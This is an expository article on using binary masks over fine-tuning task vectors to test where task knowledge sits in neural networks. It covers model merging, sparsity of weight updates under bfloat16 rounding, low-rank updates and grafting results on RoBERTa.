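# Binary masks and the location of task knowledge in fine-tuned networks

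## What it means to say that knowledge sits in part of a network

A binary mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each weight of a neural network. Researchers apply masks to networks that have learned a new task. They keep some of the changes that training made, discard the rest, and test whether the network can still do the task. Some have concluded from these experiments that a new ability sits in a small part of the network, and that several abilities can survive in one merged set of weights. How well the experiments support these conclusions depends on what "sits in" means, and the phrase can express at least five different claims.

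### Weights, fine-tuning and task vectors

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in these calculations that training adjusts to make the outputs more accurate, and a large model has millions or billions of them. Developers usually train a network in two stages. Pretraining, the expensive stage, fits the weights to a large, general collection of data. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller set of examples from one task, such as recognising traffic signs or judging whether a film review is favourable. Ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight.

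Write θ_0 for the full list of pretrained weights and θ_t for the list after fine-tuning on task t. The difference between them, taken weight by weight, is the task vector:

τ_t = θ_t − θ_0

The term comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Their proposal, task arithmetic, was to treat these differences as things one can add and subtract. Adding τ_t to the pretrained weights gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. Subtracting it is meant to make the model forget the task, and adding the vectors of several tasks is meant to produce one model that can do them all:

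θ = θ_0 + α Σ τ_t

The sum Σ τ_t is the merged vector, written τ_MTL (for "multi-task learning"). The factor α scales it, and researchers choose α using held-out validation examples. Task arithmetic spread quickly in 2023 and is now the simplest of a large family of merging methods. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes these methods as a mainstream part of building language models.

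Adding weights position by position makes sense only if the weight in a given position does a comparable job in every model. Networks trained separately may not meet this condition, because shuffling a layer's hidden units (the intermediate quantities it computes) along with their attached weights changes where the weights are but not how the network behaves. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model largely avoid this problem because their common starting point ties each unit to a role. Comparing the masks of two tasks position by position relies on the same assumption.

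### What a mask does to a task vector

Applying a mask means multiplying it with the task vector entry by entry, an operation written ∘. Here is an invented network with five weights, fine-tuned on a task A:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, θ_0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Fine-tuned, θ_A | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.70 |
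| Task vector, τ_A | 0.03 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| Mask, m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Masked vector, m ∘ τ_A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Masked model, θ_0 + m ∘ τ_A | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.70 |

The mask keeps two of five entries, so its density is 40%. Weights 3 and 5 take their fine-tuned values, and the other three return to their pretrained values. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) call combining weights in this way "grafting" in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*.

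A mask on a task vector can only undo fine-tuning, so a discarded weight returns to its pretrained value rather than to zero. Other researchers use masks to switch weights off altogether. For example, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, multiply the pretrained weights themselves by their masks, which sets each discarded weight to zero and removes whatever it held from pretraining. The two kinds of experiment can therefore give different results for the same weight.

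A mask on a merged vector can select positions, but it cannot separate the sum at each position into the contributions of the individual tasks. Suppose that a second task, B, has the task vector (0, 0.40, −0.10, 0.05, −0.20). Adding this to task A's vector gives the merged vector (0.03, 0.40, 0.40, 0.03, −0.50). The mask from the table now selects 0.40 and −0.50, where task A's own changes were 0.50 and −0.30. The best a mask can do is keep the positions where the sum is close to task A's own change. This is the idea behind the TALL-masks in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2024).

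### Normalised accuracy

Tasks differ in difficulty, so a raw accuracy of 70% may be poor on one and excellent on another. Ilharco and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the model that they fine-tuned for that task alone. Wang and colleagues do the same and average over the T tasks:

normalised accuracy = (1/T) Σ [accuracy of the tested model on task t ÷ accuracy of the fine-tuned model on task t]

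Suppose a masked model gets 81% on a task where the fine-tuned model gets 90%, and 57% on another where the fine-tuned model gets 60%. The ratios are 0.90 and 0.95, and the normalised accuracy is their average, 92.5%.

This score can be well above zero even for a mask that discards every change made by fine-tuning. If the pretrained model gets 45% on a task and the fine-tuned model gets 90%, such a mask scores 50%. A score of 100% means only that the masked and fine-tuned models are right equally often, possibly on different examples.

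### Five claims and the experiments that test them

A binary mask m keeps a subset of a network's weights, and the opposite mask, 1 − m, keeps the rest. Someone who calls an ability "localised" in the weights that m keeps may mean any of the following.

| Claim | Experiment | Outcome in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Few weights changed | Count the entries of τ_t that are not zero, or not tiny | The count is small |
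| The subset is sufficient | Run θ_0 + m ∘ τ_t on task t | The ability is still there |
| The subset is necessary | Run θ_0 + (1 − m) ∘ τ_t on task t | The ability is gone |
| The subset is specific | Run θ_0 + (1 − m) ∘ τ_t on task t and on other tasks | Task t suffers and the others do not |
| The subset is unique | Run θ_0 + m′ ∘ τ_t for other masks m′ of similar density | No very different mask does as well |

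Counting changed weights is the only one of these experiments that does not involve running the network, so we learn little from it about what the network does. A large change to a weight can hardly affect the output, while a small change can affect it a lot if the output is sensitive to that weight. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore distinguish the weights that changed most from skill localisation, which they define as sufficiency, meaning that the fine-tuned values of a very small subset of weights nearly restore the fine-tuned model's performance.

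In the masked model, every weight outside the subset keeps its pretrained value, so sufficiency means only that the subset is enough given everything that pretraining supplied. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) searches for the parts of a language model behind single facts. It warns that a subset that passes its sufficiency test may not fully encode the fact, since other parts may contribute in ways that the masks do not capture.

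Testing whether the weights are necessary requires the opposite intervention. In the five-weight example, this means resetting weights 3 and 5 to 0.10 and −0.40, leaving the other three at their fine-tuned values, and checking whether performance on task A collapses. A collapse alone proves little, because some weights matter to everything the network does, and resetting those would ruin task A along with everything else. Bayazit and colleagues therefore pair their removal criterion, "suppression", with a second one, "maintenance", which requires the damaged model to still express other facts and handle ordinary text. Elhelo and colleagues use more specific controls. They check the same fact in other question formats and other facts in the same format, and for multiple-choice questions they train the mask so that removal pushes the model towards a wrong option. Otherwise, the removal might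 only damage the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which would look the same as losing the fact.

Uniqueness is the hardest of the five to establish. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a question of identifiability, the statistical term for whether the data and assumptions determine a single answer. The paper studies networks small enough to test every candidate subnetwork. Five weights, for example, allow 2^5 = 32 masks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selects 12 neurons (single computing units) at a time in a larger language model and tests all 4,096 subsets of them. Nobody can test every mask over the full set of weights in a model of practical size. One good alternative mask is still enough to refute uniqueness, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

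Many of these experiments change a network's activations, the values it computes while processing an input, but not its weights. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two basic methods. An experimenter can copy activations from a run that went well into one that went badly and see which of them restore the behaviour, which tests whether they are sufficient for it. Or the experimenter can copy activations in the other direction and see which replacements break the behaviour, which tests whether the original activations were necessary. Neither result implies the other. The same logic applies to weights.

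### Two weights that each suffice alone

A network with two weights can show that one of these claims may be true while another is false. Its input x is 1 if a picture contains stripes and 0 if not, and it answers "striped" whenever w1·x + w2·x is greater than 0.5. Pretraining left both weights at 0, so the pretrained network never answers "striped". Fine-tuning moved both weights to 1, so the fine-tuned network is always right and its task vector is (1, 1).

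With the mask (1, 0), the sum for a striped picture is 1, which passes the threshold. The normalised accuracy is 100%, so half of the changes are sufficient. A researcher who stopped here might well report that knowledge of stripes is located in w1.

Undoing the change to w1 in the fine-tuned network gives the weights (0, 1). Their sum is again 1 and the network is still always right, so w1 is not necessary. The mask (0, 1) produces the same weights. It has the same density as the first mask but shares no weight with it, so w1 is not unique either. Specificity also fails, because undoing the change to w1 harms nothing. The claim that few weights changed is false too, since both did. Of the five claims, only sufficiency holds. Removing the ability requires undoing both changes.

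Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 makes each weight necessary and neither sufficient on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same comparison with logic gates. Breaking inputs one at a time reveals nothing in an OR gate because either input is enough, while restoring them one at a time reveals nothing in an AND gate because both are needed.

Philosophers of causation call the first case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. In a network, the remedy is to remove parts in combination, but there are soon too many combinations to test. Biologists use a related term, degeneracy, when structurally different parts perform the same function, and *Many Circuits,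 One Mechanism* (2026) draws the parallel to neural networks.

The toy network is an extreme case. Mueller expects that causes in real networks mostly add up, so removing one measurably weakens the effect even when it does not abolish it. Necessity then comes in degrees, and an experimenter should report how far accuracy fell instead of a yes or no. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the evidence for a mechanism as strong only if restoring the part brings the behaviour back, removing it destroys the behaviour, and the effect carries over to examples that were not used to find the part.

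### Why it matters which claim is true

If the goal is to store many fine-tuned models in less space, a mask only needs to be sufficient. A mask takes one bit per weight, while a separate copy of the model typically takes 32. The compression works if the pretrained weights, a merged vector and the mask together reproduce the fine-tuned model's accuracy, whether or not another mask would have worked too.

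Merging is more demanding because a merged model normally runs with every task's changes at once. A subset of changes that is enough for one task on its own may fail when combined with the rest. Whoever merges the models needs to know whether the changes for one task interfere with other tasks, and which changes serve no task and can be removed.

This matters most in unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, such as a private individual's phone number. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes erased knowledge from obfuscated knowledge, which the model no longer states in ordinary use but an attacker can bring back. In the two-weight network, resetting w1 would remove nothing. A developer who trusts a sufficiency result here may delete one copy of the knowledge and leave another. Checking one localisation method against a second does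 not help, and Boglioni and colleagues call it circular, since agreement between the two does not show that either is right.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a network, commonly find a subset that reproduces a behaviour and then explain what its parts do. If a quite different subset reproduces the behaviour equally well, the explanation may describe only one of several ways the network can produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and mistaking a sufficient subset for the only location of an ability can cause it. Méloux and colleagues allow for a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and lets people change it. That seems reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the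 knowledge is only in those weights.

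## How fine-tuning spreads its changes over the weights

"Few weights changed" is the easiest of the five claims to check, because anyone with a model's files from before and after fine-tuning can count the weights that changed. Published counts range from about 0.01% to nearly all of the weights. Much of this variation comes from the training algorithm and the number format, so a low count is weak evidence that the new ability needs only a few weights.

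### Counts after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, usually written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model typically generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from before and after each kind of training. Reinforcement learning had left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The paper counts direct preference optimisation (DPO) as reinforcement learning, although DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and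 need not generate any answers during training.

Two stored values counted as equal if they differed by no more than 10^-5. For some models the result depends heavily on that choice, as the authors' own figures for a stricter tolerance show:

| Model and training method | Unchanged at 10^-5 | Unchanged at 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
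| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

A fixed tolerance of 10^-5 treats large and small weights differently. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values above about 0.002 are more than 10^-5 apart, so any change to a weight of that size registers. Smaller weights can change a lot relative to their size without registering. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. It counts as unchanged, although the two values are about 134 representable steps apart.

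Zhu and colleagues instead used a relative test, which counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored values before and after training are identical. On a newer set of checkpoints, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. So the two kinds of training do differ, but the most striking early figures were too high.

The changes are spread across the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar shares of changed weights in nearly all the matrices they examined. The exception was the layer normalisation parameters, which rescale a layer's values. These hardly changed. Rounding is a likely reason, since these parameters are usually much larger than ordinary weights and the gaps between bfloat16 numbers widen as the numbers grow.

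They also repeated the training from the same starting model, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. The restricted runs scored slightly higher: 41.9% against 40.3% on average over five tests for DPO, and 72.2% against 69.8% on a set of maths problems for PRIME. In the DPO experiment, 94.0% of the final weights were within 10^-5 of those from the unrestricted run, and all were within 10^-4.

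Much of that match is automatic, because the restricted run holds the remaining weights at their starting values, where the first run had also left them. If these weights made up 81% of the total, as in the public Tulu 3 8B model, the two runs would agree on only about two thirds of the weights that were free to move. The accuracy figures are the stronger result. They show that a model can learn the task by changing this subset alone during training, which is different from masking a finished task vector. They don't show whether another subset of the same size would have done as well.

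Reinforcement learning changes few weights mainly because of its training data, according to Mukherjee and colleagues. A model that trains on its own answers, or on similar ones, already assigns those answers a high probability and so needs little adjustment. Their best evidence comes from cases that separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, and a version that repeats the procedure in rounds left 69.4% unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only 6.8% unchanged in one model and 7.7% in another. Penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour made hardly any difference (69.8% unchanged with the penalty, 68.8% without).

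### Steps too small for bfloat16

Bfloat16 uses 16 bits per number and carries between two and three significant decimal digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, for example, it has 128 evenly spaced values, about 0.00012 apart. A weight near 0.02 falls in this range. The computer rounds to the nearest available value, so an update that would move the weight by less than about 0.00006 leaves it unchanged.

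Training steps are often much smaller than that. An optimiser computes each step from the gradient, which measures how the training objective responds to a small change in each weight, and the learning rate sets the overall size of the steps. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, a typical step is about as large as the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight starting at the bfloat16 value nearest 0.02 would need roughly 20 steps of that size in the same direction before its stored value changed.

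Whether small steps add up depends on how the software stores the weights. If the only copy is in bfloat16, rounding removes each small step as it occurs, and the weight may never move. Altaf (2026) ran into this by accident in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. In a first round of training runs with weights in bfloat16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. Altaf then kept the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with far finer spacing, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

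Most large training runs use both formats. They keep a master copy of the weights in float32, where small steps add up, and round it to bfloat16 whenever the model processes text. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured the effect of this rounding during reinforcement learning on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The sizes of the weights and of Adam's largest possible steps were enough to predict that 95% to 98% would stay the same.

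These counts are for single steps. Over a whole run, the master copy keeps changing and more weights cross into a new bfloat16 value, so comparisons of the first and last checkpoints find more changes. Even so, a weight that looks unchanged in a published file may have moved throughout training, but not far enough to change its bfloat16 value.

### How much rounding explains

Zhu and colleagues tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate until updates that had been lost to rounding were large enough to change the weights, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, changed the number format instead. The models they trained in float32 performed identically to those trained in bfloat16 but had no sparsity in their weight updates.

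This is hard to reconcile with the original suggestion that most of the network takes no part in learning. For PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues estimated that 72% of the weights never received an update, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and 20% made up the working subnetwork. But in bfloat16 checkpoints, a weight that moved too little to register looks the same as one that never moved. In a later paper, the same group accepts that gradients would probably not be sparse at unlimited precision, and attributes the sparsity to many near-zero updates that rounding suppresses.

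Zhu and colleagues argue that numerical precision exaggerates the pattern but does not cause it, because common training software stores optimiser state in float32. In their account, each step of reinforcement learning stays close to the model's current behaviour, and the structure of the pretrained weights steers changes away from the most influential weights. Rounding then hides the smallest changes. The float32 argument is weak, because Miahi and Belilovsky found that nearly all bfloat16 values stayed the same from step to step even with a float32 master copy. Zhu and colleagues have better evidence that the changes occur in the same positions across separate runs more often than chance would predict.

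Rounding partly explains even that evidence. A larger weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes, so rounding alone would concentrate the changes among small weights, which are the same in every run that starts from the same model. Zhu and colleagues do find more changes among small weights than chance predicts. They also measured how far training rotated the strongest directions of each weight matrix, which rounding affects much less. Supervised fine-tuning rotated these directions substantially more than reinforcement learning did, even in two versions of one model that performed about equally well in mathematics. Reinforcement learning does seem to make smaller changes, and bfloat16 rounds many of them to exactly zero.

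That also fits the finding about familiar training data, which should require smaller adjustments. The size of that effect is uncertain because the published checkpoints differ in other ways. For example, reinforcement learning usually uses a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, reinforcement learning became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. A clean test would vary the source of the answers while holding the learning rate, the number of steps and the number format fixed.

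The choice of optimiser affects how many weights change even more than the data does. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, once with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and once with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%, measured with the same 10^-5 tolerance as before. Averaged over six tests with long answers allowed, the AdamW model scored 69.5% and the SGD model 70.0%. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients can still take a sizeable step. SGD keeps the step proportional to the gradient, so most steps are small enough to be lost in rounding.

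One model learned the same kind of task equally well whether 9% or 0.01% of its weights changed, and Shenfeld and colleagues' float32 models, whose changes were everywhere, did as well as sparse ones. So the number of changed weights mainly reflects the training run. A bfloat16 checkpoint satisfies the claim of sufficiency only trivially, because keeping every weight whose stored value changed and resetting the others gives back the same file.

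### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

Counting changed weights also takes for granted that the single weight is the right unit. Most of a network's weights belong to matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and an update to such a matrix can be simple without being sparse. Here is an invented update to a 3×3 matrix:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
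| Output 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Output 3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

All nine weights change, so this update is fully dense, but every row is a multiple of (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The update computes one number from the input, 0.1·x1 + 0.2·x2 + 0.3·x3, and adds 1, 3 and −2 times that number to the three outputs. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is therefore one.

A second update changes only three of the nine weights:

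| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

No row is a linear combination of the others, so this update has rank three, the maximum. It is sparse, but it acts on three independent features of the input in three different ways.

The singular value decomposition makes the comparison exact. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

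ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each v_i is a direction in the input, each u_i is a direction in the output, and the singular value σ_i is the strength of the piece. The first update has a single piece, with σ_1 = 1.4. In a coordinate system (or basis) whose axes point along the update's own directions, it has one non-zero entry, 1.4, and eight zeros, so the same update is 11% dense in this basis and 100% dense in another.

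Masking in the wrong basis can make a simple update more complicated. The three largest entries of the first update are 0.9, 0.6 and −0.6. A mask that keeps only these preserves 78% of the update's squared size but raises its rank from one to two. The masked update loses the original row pattern and no longer changes the first output.

The choice of basis is arbitrary for some parts of a network. An attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between words, contains two matrices that can be rotated together without changing the output. Before training a 4-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues rotated such matrices in one layer, and in another layer they also reshuffled the heads. These changes left the model's output the same, but the positions of the weights that training changed in those two layers now matched those from an ordinary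 run only as often as expected by chance. In the untouched layers they still matched well. Zhu and colleagues take this as proof that the pretrained structure steers the updates. However, rotation also changes the size of each weight, which affects how large an update must be to register in bfloat16, so rounding could also explain the result. Under either explanation, the positions of the changes depend on a choice of basis that doesn't affect what the model does.

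This freedom does not extend to layers where the network applies a non-linear function to each hidden unit separately, because an arbitrary rotation there would change the output. In those layers, single units and the weights attached to them are more plausibly natural parts of the network.

Real updates from reinforcement learning look more like the second matrix than the first. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) report average ranks of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, and conclude that the changed weights are few but span almost the whole space. Altaf shows that random noise scores about the same, so such figures are not very informative. In a supervised update to a model with 0.5 billion weights, 97.3% of the singular values were at least a hundredth as large as the largest one, compared with 99.6% for a random matrix of the same shape.

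Altaf also used stable rank, which gives more weight to strong directions. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, which is 1 for the first matrix above and 2 for the second. As a share of the maximum, the supervised update's stable rank was 9.7%, compared with 43.6% for noise. The update therefore had a few strong directions and many weak ones, and rounding can add more weak ones. In the DPO stage of OLMo 2, an open language model, 39% of the stored weights were unchanged, and only 13% of the directions were stronger than rounding errors could produce. In the reinforcement learning stage, the figures were 52% and 3%.

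The shape of an update, meaning the relative sizes of its singular values, doesn't indicate what the model learned. In one of Altaf's experiments, DPO trained one model on real preferences and a control on the same pairs, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them. The model trained on real preferences preferred the right answer in 65% of new pairs and the control in 51%, which is about chance, yet the stable ranks of their updates were almost equal, at 5.3% and 5.5%. The directions of the update matter more. A small Qwen3 model solved 59.5% of a set of school maths problems before fine-tuning and 64.5% after. With an update that had the same singular values but random directions, it solved only 5.8%.

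### Merging along singular directions

Two updates can change the same weights without interfering. If the rank-one update above is task A's, and task B's update adds 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 0.1·x3 to each of the three outputs, both tasks change all nine weights. But for the input (1, 2, 3), task B's contribution is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0, so the merged matrix gives the same output as task A's alone. If all of task A's inputs are multiples of (1, 2, 3), adding task B's update doesn't change any of task A's outputs.

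Several merging methods use this fact by working with directions instead of positions. *PACT* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. The first, task singular vectors, decomposes each task's update into its singular directions and adjusts them so that directions from different tasks interfere less. The second, Iso-C, adds the updates, decomposes the sum, and replaces all its singular values with their average. If these were 6, 2 and 1, Iso-C would set each of them to 3. This strengthens the weaker directions, which may be needed for one of the tasks, relative to the dominant one.

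A mask over single weights cannot strengthen or weaken one direction, because doing so usually changes every entry of the matrix slightly. If methods that adjust directions can combine abilities without choosing which weights to keep, then a successful weight mask shows only that dividing a task vector by weight position is one workable approach. Similarly, an ability that survives in a few singular directions is not necessarily stored there in any stronger sense than one that survives in a few weights.

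Most merging methods use only the changes from fine-tuning, whether they divide them by position or by direction. Shi and colleagues argue that this misses weights that a task depends on but that fine-tuning barely changed, presumably because their pretrained values already suited the task. For pairs of image recognition tasks, they searched for weights that strongly affected accuracy on task A and changed very little during its fine-tuning, but changed a lot during fine-tuning on task B. These weights made up less than 2% of the model.

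Resetting these weights to their pretrained values did no harm. A model fine-tuned to recognise cars scored 86.5% before and 86.6% after. Adding task B's changes at the same positions, multiplied by 30, reduced accuracy to 5.0%, while the same treatment of equally many random weights left it at 70.6%. A factor of 30 is far larger than anything in ordinary merging, where the damage was modest. Restoring these weights to their pretrained values in ordinary merged models raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points in the five pairs highlighted in the paper. A mask made from task A's vector would probably drop these weights because task A's changes to them are unimportant, but that doesn't show whether the weights themselves matter.

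### Choosing in advance where changes can go

Developers can also decide before training which weights may change. Zhu and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using masks computed from the pretrained weights alone. One mask let only the most influential half of the weights change, and training progressed more slowly than with any other mask they tried. Another allowed changes to small weights and to those outside the influential half, about 70% of the total. Training with this mask closely followed unrestricted training and reached comparable accuracy. Confining changes to about 70% of the weights is much weaker localisation than the first checkpoint comparisons found, where 5% to 30% of the weights changed.

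Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAMFT*, restrict training so that the resulting models will merge well. Their masks apply to singular directions instead of single weights. The method decomposes each pretrained matrix into input directions V and output directions U, and every task's update then has to take the form

ΔW = α U (M ∘ B) Vᵀ

Here M holds the numbers that training adjusts, B is the binary mask, and α is a scaling factor. Each entry of M controls how strongly one input direction feeds into one output direction. The method chooses the masks by running a small sample of each task's data through the pretrained model and computing the gradient for every entry. An entry is contested if it matters to several tasks and training on them would move it in different directions. Each task receives the entries that matter most to it, with a penalty for contested ones, and the most contested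 entries go to only one task.

The authors trained a language model with 1 billion weights on seven tasks separately. They then merged the results with TIES, a method that drops small changes and resolves disagreements about sign. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the seven tasks:

| Training method | Separate models | Merged model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights free | 0.569 | 0.418 | 73.5% |
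| LoRA (low-rank updates) | 0.558 | 0.329 | 59.0% |
| SVFT (singular directions, no conflict check) | 0.478 | 0.352 | 73.6% |
| MergOPT (all weights free, trained to withstand merging) | 0.555 | 0.442 | 79.7% |
| CAMFT | 0.557 | 0.464 | 83.3% |

CAMFT's separate models lose little performance, and it loses the least when the models are merged. SVFT also trains in singular directions and trains the same number of values per task, but it does clearly worse, which suggests that the choice of entries matters as well as their number. MergOPT comes fairly close to CAMFT without restricting which weights can change, so tasks do not need separate locations to merge reasonably well. Some large losses are not visible in the averages. On a set of science questions, CAMFT's separate model scored 0.661, against 0.791 with all weights free, and its merged model was also behind.

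The developers of a model trained this way know where each task's changes are because they chose the locations, but those locations are defined by singular directions, not by individual weights. Each entry of M corresponds to a rank-one matrix that generally affects every weight in the layer. Comparing the seven task vectors position by position would therefore show that nearly every task changed nearly every weight, even though no two tasks share any of the most contested entries of M.

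## Finding a small subset that is enough for one task

CAMFT sets limits, before training, on where a task's changes can go. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limits, so finding the changes that matter requires a search afterwards. Panigrahi and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that 0.01% of a language model's weights, fewer than 8,500, were enough to preserve most of what it had learned in fine-tuning. The result depends heavily on how the model was trained.

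### How grafting searches for a mask

A grafted model has the weights θ_0 + m ∘ τ_t, where m is the mask. Write L_t for the loss, the measure of error on task t that training tries to reduce. The ideal mask solves this problem:

minimise L_t(θ_0 + m ∘ τ_t) over all masks m with at most s ones

There are far too many masks to try, and gradient methods cannot adjust an entry that must be exactly 0 or 1. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore let the entries take values in between during the search:

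m = m_0 ∘ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − m_0) ∘ σ(S)

The starting mask m_0 selects the 0.001% of weights that changed most in fine-tuning. S is a list of numbers, one per weight, and the sigmoid function σ maps each one to a value between 0 and 1. A mask entry keeps its starting value where σ(S) is near 0 and flips where it is near 1. All entries of σ(S) begin near 0, so the search begins at m_0.

It then takes 100 gradient steps on S, using the task's labelled examples. Stopping early keeps the mask small, because nothing in the formula penalises its size. For a weight outside the starting mask, the slope that guides the search is

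∂L_t/∂S_i = g_i · τ_i · σ(S_i) · (1 − σ(S_i))

where g_i is the gradient of the loss for weight i in the current grafted model. The search therefore adds a weight when moving it towards its fine-tuned value would reduce the loss. Both τ_i and the sigmoid terms are tiny at the start, which is probably why the learning rate is as high as 10 million.

The search does not change the weights' values, but it learns from labelled data, so some of the mask's success may come from the search itself.

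### What the grafts preserved

The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small English language model from 2019, and 13 tasks such as judging reviews, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task with SGD. These are the averages for the 12 tasks that they trained with 4,096 examples per class:

| | Single-sentence tasks | Two-sentence tasks |
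|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fine-tuned | 92.0% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, grafted | 91.3% | 80.9% |
| Calibration error, fine-tuned | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Calibration error, grafted | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Same answer from both models | 95.2% | 88.9% |

Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on the single-sentence tasks and 3.4 points on the two-sentence tasks, and every graft kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score. (Two of the tasks use F1 instead of accuracy, which suits unbalanced classes better.) With only 64 examples per class, three of the 13 grafts kept just 93% to 94%. On two-sentence tasks, the grafted and fine-tuned models gave different answers to about one example in nine.

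Some of the accuracy that a graft keeps comes from the pretrained model. A comparison of masks that all keep 0.01% of the weights gives a better idea of what the search achieved:

| Task | Fine-tuned | Learned mask | Most sensitive weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News (news topics) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI (does this text answer the question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
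| QQP (duplicate questions, F1) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The "most sensitive" weights are those whose changes most affect the pretrained model's output. The random masks probably score about the same as the pretrained model, since making them 100 times denser raised no score by more than two points. With the random masks' scores as the baseline, the learned masks preserved all of the improvement from fine-tuning on SST-2, 94% on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP, which is a strong result for so few weights. Masks of the most-changed weights did much worse than learned masks at low densities.

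The last part of the improvement takes many more weights to recover. On QNLI, a mask of 1% of the weights scored 86.5%, which is 1.8 points above the 0.01% mask and still 1.5 points below the fine-tuned model. GPT-2 small needed 0.05% of its weights for similar results, and RoBERTa models trained on up to 50,000 examples per class needed 0.03%.

Grafting also improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between the two across groups of examples. For example, a model that is 90% confident on a group of examples and right on 80% of them has a gap of 10 points. The fine-tuned models had learned their training examples perfectly and were overconfident on new ones.

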